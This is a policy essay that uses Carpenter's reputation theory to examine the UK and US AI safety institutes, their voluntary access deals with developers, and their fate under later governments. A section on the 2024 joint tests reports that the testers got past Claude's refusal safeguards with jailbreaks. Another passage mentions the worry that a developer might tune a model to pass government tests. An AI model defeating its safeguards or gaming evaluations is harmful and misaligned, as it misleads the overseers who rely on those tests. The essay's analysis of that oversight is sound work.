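# Bureaucratic reputation and the authority of AI safety institutes

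## How agencies gain power through reputation

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced one in 2023. Neither can block the release of a model, and both have relied on developers agreeing to the tests, so it is unclear what their authority rests on and how easily a government could take it away.

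Some older agencies ended up with far more power than their statutes gave them, while others never managed to use the power they had on paper. To explain this difference, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in influential work that an agency's power depends heavily on what the people who watch it believe it can do. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter 2001) follows three US government departments from the Civil War to 1928. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter 2010) examines the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States.

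### Reputation and its audiences

*Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. An audience is any group whose judgement of the agency affects its power, such as legislators, companies, scientists, journalists, patients and other agencies. Audiences differ in what they believe about an agency. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the mass public thinks of the FDA as the body that has kept people safe and usually "gets it right". Drug companies see it as an agency that can ruin ten years of work.

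Carpenter sorts beliefs about an agency into four dimensions. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes them as a set of questions. Performance is whether the agency makes the right decision. Technical reputation is whether it has the know-how and methods to do so. Procedural reputation is whether officials follow the required legal and scientific procedures. Moral reputation is whether they show compassion for the people their decisions affect and avoid improper influence.

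The same decision can improve an agency's reputation on one dimension with one audience and damage it on another dimension with a different audience. For years the FDA held that its approval of a drug's label did not stop injured patients from suing the manufacturer in state courts. In the 2000s it reversed that position, which suited the manufacturers. In Pharmaceutical Executive's interview *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010), Carpenter said this made the agency look "inconsistent and obsequious". The reversal damaged the FDA's standing as a fair and independent body among people already looking for signs that industry controlled it, though it did not affect the agency's skill at evaluating clinical trials.

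### What it takes to be left alone

In Carpenter's 2001 book, bureaucratic autonomy means that officials act as they wish and that politicians and organised interests let them, despite preferring something else. Politicians keep the legal right to overrule the agency, but the consequences deter them from using it. Bertelli and Busuioc (2020), in *Reputation‐Sourced Authority and the Prospect of Unchecked Bureaucratic Power*, identify two such consequences in Carpenter's account. Overruling the agency would either sacrifice benefits that the public can see or start a fight with a coalition that the agency has built around its programme.

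Carpenter sets three conditions for this kind of autonomy. The agency's officials must want different things from the politicians above them, since otherwise the politicians have nothing to defer to. They must have a capacity to analyse, plan and run programmes that no one else in the political system can match, because politicians will take a good alternative if they can find one. And the agency's reputation must rest on many separate networks, so that it is not tied to a single party, class or industry.

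The Department of Agriculture met all three conditions. In 1905 its chief forester, Gifford Pinchot, persuaded Congress to move the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own. Two years earlier Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House and perhaps the most powerful politician in the country, had attacked the plan on the House floor and called Pinchot's bureau "a cheat and a fraud". Pinchot responded by publicising the bureau's work and enlisting allies who agreed on almost nothing else: the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers' organisations, the National Board of Trade, and members of the committee that had applauded Cannon. Once in charge of the forests, he imposed fees on logging, mining and ranching that the 1905 act had not provided for. Congress complained but did little. In 1906 Harvey Wiley, who ran the department's chemistry bureau,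 won a national food and drug law after a twenty-year campaign backed by more than a hundred organisations, which continued to defend the bureau after the law passed.

The Post Office gained similar power with hardly any scientists. In the early 1890s Congress resisted its plans for new services, citing its deficit. Postal officials cut the deficit, courted the press, farmers and moral reformers, and over two decades won free mail delivery to farms, savings banks in post offices and a parcel service whose prices they had wide freedom to set. Under Anthony Comstock, who pursued pornography sent through the mail, the department also became a feared moral police force. When President Theodore Roosevelt and congressional Republicans tried after 1905 to use that force against their political opponents, postal officials refused. The theory explains how agencies gain power but, as Comstock's example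 shows, doesn't guarantee that they will do good with it.

Carpenter calls the Interior Department perhaps the feeblest agency in American government before the New Deal, though on paper it looked stronger than either of the other two. It held vast public lands, paid billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans and had beneficiaries in every state. But on pensions it followed the wishes of congressional Republicans and the Grand Army of the Republic, the veterans' organisation, so it had neither preferences of its own nor a broad base of support. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on irrigating dry western land, before it had the capacity to use such powers. Within about a decade its Reclamation Service had squandered the money, and Congress put every project under outside review.

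The obvious rival explanations do not fit the three cases, which strengthens the comparison. Size does not explain why Agriculture and the Post Office gained power and Interior did not, because Agriculture was among the smallest departments and the Post Office among the largest. Scientific credentials do not explain the difference either, nor do ties to rural voters, since Interior had many.

Whether postal officials drove the changes is more contested. Samuel Kernell and Michael McDonald, whose work the history site Bunk summarises, argue that members of Congress had their own reasons for wanting rural delivery, because voters had begun to expect services that the old system of handing out post office jobs could not provide. Carpenter (2002), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, responded by pointing to the order of events. Postmaster General John Wanamaker began asking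 for money in 1889, and the House allowed $10,000 for an experiment. Trials in 1891 and 1892 showed that rural routes could pay for themselves. Wanamaker then called for petitions from farmers and raised his request to $6 million, which Congress refused. The programme grew quickly only from 1898, when postal officials began requiring a petition for each route.

That sequence is good evidence that officials started rural delivery, but weaker evidence about who kept it growing. According to Carpenter's own notes, spending levelled off between 1908 and 1912 because Republicans had all the routes they wanted. When an agency gets what the politicians who oversee it also want, an observer can't tell whether they deferred to it or simply agreed with it, so the outcome isn't evidence of the agency's autonomy.

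### The FDA's three forms of power

Carpenter divides the power that the FDA gains from its reputation into directive, gatekeeping and conceptual power. Directive power is the ability to give companies orders, for instance to open a factory for inspection or to change how they make a drug. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Most of its effect is invisible, because a company that expects a refusal will often abandon a compound halfway through testing. Conceptual power is the ability to set the vocabulary, methods and tools that other people work with. For example, FDA officials established the practices, now used by drug developers all over the world, of testing new medicines in three phases and showing that a generic copy is "bioequivalent" to the original, meaning that the body absorbs it in the same way. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA employee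 who writes as learninghealthadam singles out conceptual power as the central insight of Carpenter's book.

The thalidomide case linked the FDA's reputation to its power. A 1938 law required companies to send the FDA evidence of a drug's safety before selling it, but an application took effect automatically if officials raised no objection within a set time, normally sixty days. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly objected that the safety evidence was inadequate, and each objection restarted the clock. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had connected the drug with severe birth defects, and in March 1962 the company withdrew its application. That July the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page. In October Congress passed a stalled drug bill without a dissenting vote.

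The 1962 law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and barred them from selling it until the FDA had explicitly approved it. Soon afterwards, the agency wrote rules that set out the three phases of human trials.

The FDA's legal authority and its reputation reinforced each other. The 1938 law let Kelsey withhold approval of thalidomide, which made the agency's reputation and gave Congress a reason to strengthen its approval power in 1962. Because every company then needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, everyone adopted the agency's categories. Carpenter also shows that FDA officials had been pressing companies for evidence of effectiveness during the 1950s, before any law clearly told them to, so the 1962 act partly codified what the agency was already doing. In some respects, then, reputation came before legal authority. But the FDA always had some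 form of veto while it built its conceptual power, so we can't tell from its history whether an agency could build such power without one.

Carpenter told Pharmaceutical Executive that foreign regulators had copied the FDA's structures and procedures, sometimes quietly and sometimes while resisting its decisions, so the agency's concepts can spread to places where it has no legal force. In the same interview, however, Carpenter expected the FDA's gatekeeping power to weaken as other countries' drug markets grew, because a veto matters less to a company that can profit elsewhere.

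Fame for refusing thalidomide also made the FDA cautious, and Carpenter modeled that caution mathematically in a 2002 article, *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval*. In the model, reviewers start with an uncertain estimate of a new drug's harm and revise it as results come in. At every moment they can approve the drug or wait for more evidence. The expected damage to the agency's reputation from approving is the estimated harm multiplied by the reputational damage per unit of harm. Approval is also nearly irreversible, because the agency would still be blamed for the harm if it later withdrew the drug. Each month of waiting, however, brings pressure from patients, companies and the press. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to approve the drug as soon as the estimated harm falls below a threshold, which is higher when the pressure is stronger. Two drugs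 with identical evidence can therefore be approved at different speeds if one disease has richer patient groups and more press coverage than the other, and Carpenter found that pattern in the FDA's actual review times.

Even this agency could be weakened without repeal of the 1962 law. According to Carpenter, appointees hostile to regulation demoralised the career staff during the George W. Bush years, and many talented people left.

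### FEMA and the limits of a good name

The hardest case for the theory is the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the US government's response to disasters. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992 and left 160,000 people homeless, FEMA's hurricane team had to buy walkie-talkies from Radio Shack because the agency's national security division controlled the satellite phones. Congress threatened to abolish the agency unless it improved. A new director, James Lee Witt, closed the national security division, brought in deputies with disaster experience and began moving people and supplies into place ahead of storms. By 1997 President Clinton was calling FEMA one of the "most popular agencies in government".

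The political scientist Patrick Roberts has argued both for and against the view that reputation protected the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after the attacks of September 2001. In *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003*, Roberts (2004) argued that it did. The White House wanted to turn FEMA towards counterterrorism after the attacks, and in March 2003 the agency lost its independence and joined the new Department of Homeland Security. Roberts found that FEMA nevertheless stayed much the same while other agencies in the department went through upheaval.

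In an essay for the Hoover Institution after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Roberts wrote that FEMA had lost most of what made it good. Witt's team had been replaced by people with little disaster experience, including the director, Michael Brown, who came from the International Arabian Horse Association. Career staff had left. The Department of Homeland Security had moved the grants that helped states prepare for disasters into a separate office, despite Brown's warning that this would "shatter agency morale". Roberts's fuller 2006 study, *FEMA and the Prospects for Reputation-Based Autonomy*, drew on the same history.

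An agency with an excellent reputation lost control of its own work within a few years, and the politicians responsible faced no visible consequences until people had drowned. This is a serious problem for the view that a good reputation protects an agency. Politicians hold back only if they expect to suffer for interfering, and when an agency deals with rare catastrophes, they have little reason to expect that in any particular year.

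Defenders of the theory can reply that FEMA was popular without being autonomous in Carpenter's sense. Roberts had already noted in 2004 that it lacked the organised interest groups that support agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency. Witt built FEMA's reputation by serving powerful politicians, whom Pinchot and Wiley had made their names by opposing. Members of Congress could take credit for fast help in their districts. Some of the admiration also came from larger payments and from luck, since no truly catastrophic disaster struck during Witt's eight years. FEMA had loosened its spending controls to get aid out quickly, which pleased disaster victims and their representatives, but oversight committees later began to worry about where the money was going. FEMA's reputation for handling floods and hurricanes also didn't help it much once the government cared most about terrorism,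 which Witt had deliberately kept a small part of the agency's work.

The reply is persuasive about FEMA, which had capacity but neither distinct preferences nor broad networks of support. But if every agency that loses its autonomy is judged never to have had the right kind of reputation, no case could count against the theory. The only fair way to use the theory is to look for an agency's networks before political conditions change, and then see whether they hold.

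FEMA's later history suggests that statutes alone may not protect an agency. Cutter (2025), in *History shows why FEMA is essential in disasters*, traces complaints about red tape and inexperienced leaders back to FEMA's loss of independent status. Congress had tried to repair some of the damage in 2006 with a law that forbids the Secretary of Homeland Security to reduce FEMA's functions substantially unless a new act allows it. Dan Farber, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in Legal Planet's *Noem's Disastrous Reign at FEMA* (2026) that Secretary Kristi Noem seemed to ignore that law. By Farber's account, Noem insisted on personally reviewing every payment above $100,000, a backlog built up, and almost a tenth of the workforce left. Farber openly opposes Noem, and the claim that the secretary disregarded the law is a critic's legal judgement. Still, a protective clause needs somebody with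 the will and the standing to enforce it, so an agency that has one still depends on its audiences.

### Measuring reputation

Roberts measured FEMA's reputation by counting favourable and unfavourable editorials in major newspapers, and also interviewed 23 people, mostly current or former senior FEMA staff. Later researchers have sorted news stories by the dimension of reputation being praised or attacked, trained software to do the same with social media posts, and surveyed the public or an agency's stakeholders.

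Press counts are a biased measure of reputation because they capture one audience, mostly when something has gone wrong. They miss the regard that congressional aides or a company's engineers do not express publicly, as well as the views of the agency's own employees. *Perceived Organizational Reputation and Employee Outcomes* (2025) starts from the complaint that the theory looks only at outsiders. This gap matters a good deal for an expert agency, which can lose capacity when its staff leave.

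Bertelli and Busuioc argue that audiences often cannot tell real expertise from expertise that an agency has merely persuaded them it has. Any opinion survey will therefore record both as the same thing. Bertelli and Busuioc's larger worry is for democracy, because an agency's admirers, whom nobody elected, make it politically risky for elected politicians to supervise the agency.

People can say they approve of an agency without doing anything to support it. By Roberts's measures, FEMA's standing improved enormously after 1993, but hardly any of the people who thought well of it could stop the Department of Homeland Security from taking its grants away. An agency needs to know who would use their money, votes or time to defend it, and no one has a good way to measure that before a political fight begins.

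### Six questions for the institutes

No published study appears to apply the whole of Carpenter's theory to AI safety institutes. Carried over to them, his three conditions and three forms of power come down to these questions:

- Has the institute pressed for anything that the government of the day did not already want?
- Can it do tests that companies, universities and private laboratories cannot do, or will not?
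- Which groups, with little else in common, would pay a price to defend it?
- Can it order a developer to hand over a model or fix a fault?
- Can it keep a model off the market, or do developers change their plans because they expect it to object?
- Do people use its terms, tests and standards when they are free to use someone else's?

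## 2023 and 2024: expertise and voluntary access

### Two institutes without a statute

In April 2023 the British government announced a taskforce to study the large AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. It modelled the taskforce on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce and gave it £100 million. The chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

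The taskforce belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had about 1,500 civil servants. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) admitted in its first progress report that only one of them researched frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, when Hogarth arrived in June. Eleven weeks later, its team had more than fifty years of combined experience in the field. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

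In November 2023, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, ministers turned the taskforce into the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). They did this through a policy paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), rather than an act of Parliament, so a later minister could shrink or redirect the institute without a vote. The institute would not be a regulator, declare any system safe or be responsible for decisions about release. Ministers promised to continue its annual funding until the end of the decade if it could show that it still needed the money.

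Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that UK AISI had 23 technical researchers by February, including Jade Leung from OpenAI and Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Hogarth's core performance measure was the staff's combined years of frontier AI experience, which had risen from 150 to 168 since November. By May, the technical team had more than 30 members, according to UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*.

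The American institute had a weaker start. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement science. Congress never authorised or funded it. Stanford lent it the political philosopher Rob Reich for free in 2024. Reich (2025), in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, recalls that the institute ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget and had 20 to 25 people that summer. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) put the British budget at around ten times the American one.

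US AISI attracted well-known people. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on making models do what people intend. According to NIST (2024), he had also launched a leading program for testing AI companies' models independently, which is now part of the nonprofit METR.

The institute also benefited from NIST's reputation. NIST has about 3,400 staff and a record of writing voluntary standards that companies adopt, notably in cybersecurity. When US AISI signed its first agreements with developers, NIST described the institute as building on a "more than 120-year legacy" in measurement. About 280 organisations joined the institute's AI safety consortium. Respect for NIST also crossed party lines. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's choice for Commerce Secretary, told senators in early 2025 that it had "some of the greatest scientists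 in the world" (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). But NIST had earned that respect through much older work, so a politician could admire it and still see no reason to protect the institute, an office of two dozen people.

### The access bargain

The British arrangement began in May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the government test their models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access". According to TIME, officials were still trying to work out what that meant.

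Officials first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, which would have let them examine a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The companies refused because the weights were their most valuable property and handing them to one government would invite requests from others. Officials realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately conceded that it had been a mistake.

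The two sides then settled on a compromise. Testers would send their questions to a model running on the company's computers. The company would keep no logs of the tests and would not ask individual testers to identify themselves, because some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them. The testers would not enter classified information. Irving explained that they could learn whether a model could help someone work with a dangerous virus by asking about a harmless one that required the same skills.

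This last restriction weakened the best argument for having a government tester. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Donelan (2023) told a House of Lords committee that only governments could run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge. Under the compromise, officials could use that knowledge to design a question but could not type it in themselves.

At Bletchley, a wider group of nine companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, agreed that governments should test their next models before and after release, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. In April 2024, however, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI access before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Anthropic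 had released Claude 3 without a testing window, and its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that an American company should only have to follow American rules.

Politico seems to have been right about the missing access. Hogarth had written in February that UK AISI had begun testing models from "leading AI companies" before release, but TIME later identified only one model from those months, Google's Gemini Ultra. It is harder to tell whether the other companies broke a promise, because nobody had published the text of an agreement and readers of the newsletter argued over whether a written one existed. The companies did not deny in their replies that they had agreed to something, so they probably violated the spirit of a commitment, but the commitment was too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

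Anthropic changed course within months. In June 2024 it let UK AISI test a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that the access was shallow, since Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access.

The American agreements were more formal. On 29 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with US AISI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* said the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with the companies on ways to measure and reduce risks. The memoranda were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

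In return the companies got free expert feedback and something to tell their customers. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* cited the two institutes' tests of the company's new model. OpenAI mentioned their tests in its safety report on o1 but left out the results. The memoranda may also have helped the companies argue against compulsory tests, since they were already submitting to voluntary ones. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) noted that the memoranda came during a push for binding rules, including a disputed California bill.

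NIST's announcement contained no rule about who could publish the findings. In practice, the institutes published summaries of their joint tests after the models were released, and UK AISI kept much of its other work secret. TIME found that the institute, citing security and intellectual property, often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them.

A developer that refused access faced some embarrassment but no legal penalty. That was still true in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

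### The joint tests of 2024

The two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. They published their findings four weeks after the first release and thirteen days after the second.

In many of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testers' software gave it a task and tools such as a command line, carried out each action it proposed, returned the result, and repeated this until the model finished or ran out of steps. For Claude, staff first used practice tasks to find and fix prompts or settings that limited its performance, then ran the full set. They compared each model with several that were already public.

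| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public hacking challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice" level hacking tasks, share solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving another AI model, where 100% is the best human result | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks, share solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
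| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks, share solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The figures come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Many of the gaps mean little; Claude's deficit on the public hacking challenges, for example, is one challenge out of forty. The version of o1 the institutes received also had trouble using tools, so the testers had to build workarounds, and o1's scores may understate what a better-tuned version could do.

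On multiple-choice questions about biology research, Claude did much worse than human experts in most categories. When US AISI gave Claude bioinformatics software, the model beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI withheld its own biology findings for both models.

The least flattering result concerned Claude's safeguards, which are meant to make it refuse harmful requests. US AISI attacked them with publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round them, and most succeeded. UK AISI also used its own private attacks and found that users could routinely bypass the safeguards. The institutes noted that other developers' systems had the same weakness. They did not report a safeguards test for o1.

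The institutes did not say how long the testers had, only that it was a "limited period". In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned that users with more time would probably find better ways to use the model and to defeat its safeguards. They also told readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was safe or fit for release.

Both companies saw the findings before release. Neither institute reported that a company had delayed or altered a model in response. The companies may have made fixes privately, but outsiders cannot check. Anthropic released Claude in the same month that two governments had broken its safeguards. Nothing published about these two tests shows that the institutes had even informal gatekeeping power.

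The tests are better evidence of expertise, especially for the British institute. US AISI's published scores came largely from public benchmarks that a university or company could have run. UK AISI had privately written 32 of its 47 hacking challenges, as well as its software and reasoning tasks. US AISI's advantage was its access to the rest of the government. Specialists from the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped it test o1. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, said on leaving that no other group in the US government could match its technical skill. But Irving told TIME that, at the current level of access, only the AI companies themselves could run some of the experiments needed to rule out dangerous behaviour.

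### Who was watching

The evidence from these two years allows a rough attempt at sorting the institutes' audiences by Carpenter's four dimensions of reputation.

Developers judged the institutes on technical skill and procedure. They wanted testers who understood the models, kept secrets and did not delay releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Brad Smith of Microsoft all praised UK AISI at its launch. This praise required nothing of them, and months later, according to Politico, OpenAI had still not shared a model before release.

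Ministers and legislators looked mainly at performance. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI safety. Labour, which replaced his government in July 2024, had promised binding rules for the most powerful models but had put none before Parliament by January 2025. In Washington, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced a bill in April 2024 that would have established US AISI in law, the closest the institute came to bipartisan protection.

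Security agencies cared about technical skill and discretion, and they contributed their own experts' time. In October 2024 Biden ordered US AISI to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests. Researchers also judged the institutes on technical grounds, and some thought well enough of them to give up industry jobs and join. Even Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a well-known sceptic about catastrophic AI risk, hoped that UK AISI would bring "hard data" to the field.

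The moral dimension, whether anyone was protecting people from these companies, mattered most to the public. Sunak said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that companies could not "mark their own homework". But so many results were secret that the public had to trust that it was being protected.

The institutes had a narrower base of support than Gifford Pinchot, whose alliance included ranchers, women's clubs and conservationists. Nearly all of the institutes' supporters worked on AI or national security, and the developers, whose cooperation the institutes needed most, could withdraw it at any time.

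### Depending on the companies under test

Critics worry that a tester who needs a company's permission cannot risk offending it. The best evidence for this comes from UK AISI's own staff. After the dispute over weights, officials concluded that staying on good terms with the laboratories mattered more than winning the argument. "We want to preserve our relationships with labs," Irving told TIME, adding that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". The British government also hoped that the same companies would invest in the country. A tester in this position can become too lenient without falsifying anything, by asking for less access or saying less in public.

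Reich replies that the companies need the tester too. If they let a government body examine their models, they can credibly say that they are not the only ones evaluating them, and they gain some protection if a disaster leads to lawsuits. Reich thought the original commitments had been easy to negotiate for that reason, and knew of no company that had left the arrangement by the time Trump took office in January 2025.

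The published findings on Claude's safeguards partly support Reich. Two institutes embarrassed Anthropic soon after it gave them access, and the company did not end the relationship. But the embarrassment was mild, because every rival had the same weakness and the model had already been on sale for a month.

Reich's argument also has a gap, because a company needs a credible outside tester but not any particular one. Anthropic had METR examine Claude 3.5 Sonnet alongside UK AISI in June 2024, and a company unhappy with one government could turn to another. A company also benefits from having been tested, whatever the test found. Reich worried at the time that people would mistake US AISI for a safety certification agency, and a developer gains from that mistake without fixing anything. On balance, the companies' need for credibility explains why they kept allowing tests, but it gives much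 less reason to expect them to accept a tester's unwelcome advice.

### What a veto would add

Approval power would reverse this dependence, because a developer would need the tester's consent before it could sell a model. *An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Carpenter and Carson Ezell, defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on the results. Such a law would fill the largest gaps in the 2024 bargain, because developers could no longer skip the tests and a bad result could stop a release.

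Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless argue that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. Regulators would struggle to define the product, because a developer can update a model the week after approval, while a pill stays the same. The institutes cautioned that a changed version of Claude might produce different results. The harms are also deeply uncertain, and for a new kind of AI, nobody may have even the rough first estimate that drug reviewers start from. Harm may spread well beyond a model's users, and responsibility is scattered among the companies that train, adapt and deploy it. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that governments could overcome some of these problems by learning from other forms of AI regulation and improving their tests.

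The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* objects on different grounds, arguing that making UK AISI a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. Developers may indeed trust it less, since they would have more to hide from a body that could punish them. But the FDA built its scientific reputation while holding a veto, which gives some reason to doubt the objection. Irving's caution about the tests is harder to answer, because if evaluators cannot confidently rule out a danger, a licence based on their results would imply more assurance than they can give.

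In April 2024 four US senators, led by the Republican Mitt Romney, proposed mandatory licensing for developers of the most advanced models. Congress enacted neither that plan nor the bill to establish US AISI in law. When Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, the institute was still based on an executive order that the next president could revoke.

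## 2025 and 2026: the US institute loses control of its work

### A new name and a new mission

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The US institute survived the revocation because the Commerce Department had set it up and could choose to keep it. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. The same month, AI safety groups protested at reports that NIST was about to dismiss many of its newer staff, a group that included almost everyone at the institute.

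In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). CAISI would still check commercial models for threats to national security, but it was now also meant to "enhance" American innovation. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration told CAISI to work with American developers and to evaluate Chinese models, including for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

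CAISI published its first evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September and reported serious security weaknesses. By the spring of 2026 it had evaluated a newer DeepSeek model and agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys software for other federal agencies, assess AI products, according to NIST. The institute was still testing models under a president who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, though many people had expected it to stop. Its reputation seems to have protected it, but the White House also had its own uses for the tests, especially those of Chinese models, and may have kept them for that reason.

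### Burns, Fall and the May agreements

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI. Within days it replaced Burns with Chris Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started work. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, Burns was reportedly pushed out after four days on the job. Mitchell's sources said the department changed its mind while Burns was still completing the hiring process.

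The department gave no reason beyond wanting a different direction. At the time, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Representative Ro Khanna wrote in a letter that many people believed hostility to Anthropic explained the decision (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). If they were right, the industry experience that had given the institute its technical reputation had become a political liability.

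The developers kept cooperating. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test their models before and after release. Commerce had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new mission. All five companies were working with the institute even though its leadership had just changed twice, which suggests that they valued federal testing more than any particular director.

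Documents about the testing agreements later disappeared from CAISI's website, according to press reports that Khanna cited in August. NIST's list of CAISI announcements is consistent with those reports. It goes from the spring evaluation of DeepSeek to a June entry about a model from another Chinese company, with no entry for the May agreements. Removing such documents makes it harder for outsiders to know what a developer has promised, though it does not cancel the agreement.

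### What Executive Order 14409 does

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA in charge of a new system for testing the most capable models. They had 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary scheme for access.

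Under the scheme, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, using a threshold based on the classified tests. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. This is meant to let the partners strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers can use the model. Because the partners get the model before the public does, the government could see it more than a month before its public release. An earlier draft of the order had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

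The order also states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. The order therefore lets the NSA classify a model but not keep it off the market.

CAISI does not appear in the order. The Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, is only one of the officials the three lead agencies must consult. The order also does not specify who should test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, because its threshold concerns only hacking.

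The White House discussed the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release it (ARI, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). Developers now have to learn in private how officials decide whether a model is covered, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the procedure fairly.

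### What CAISI stopped publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while other agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI would continue testing internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

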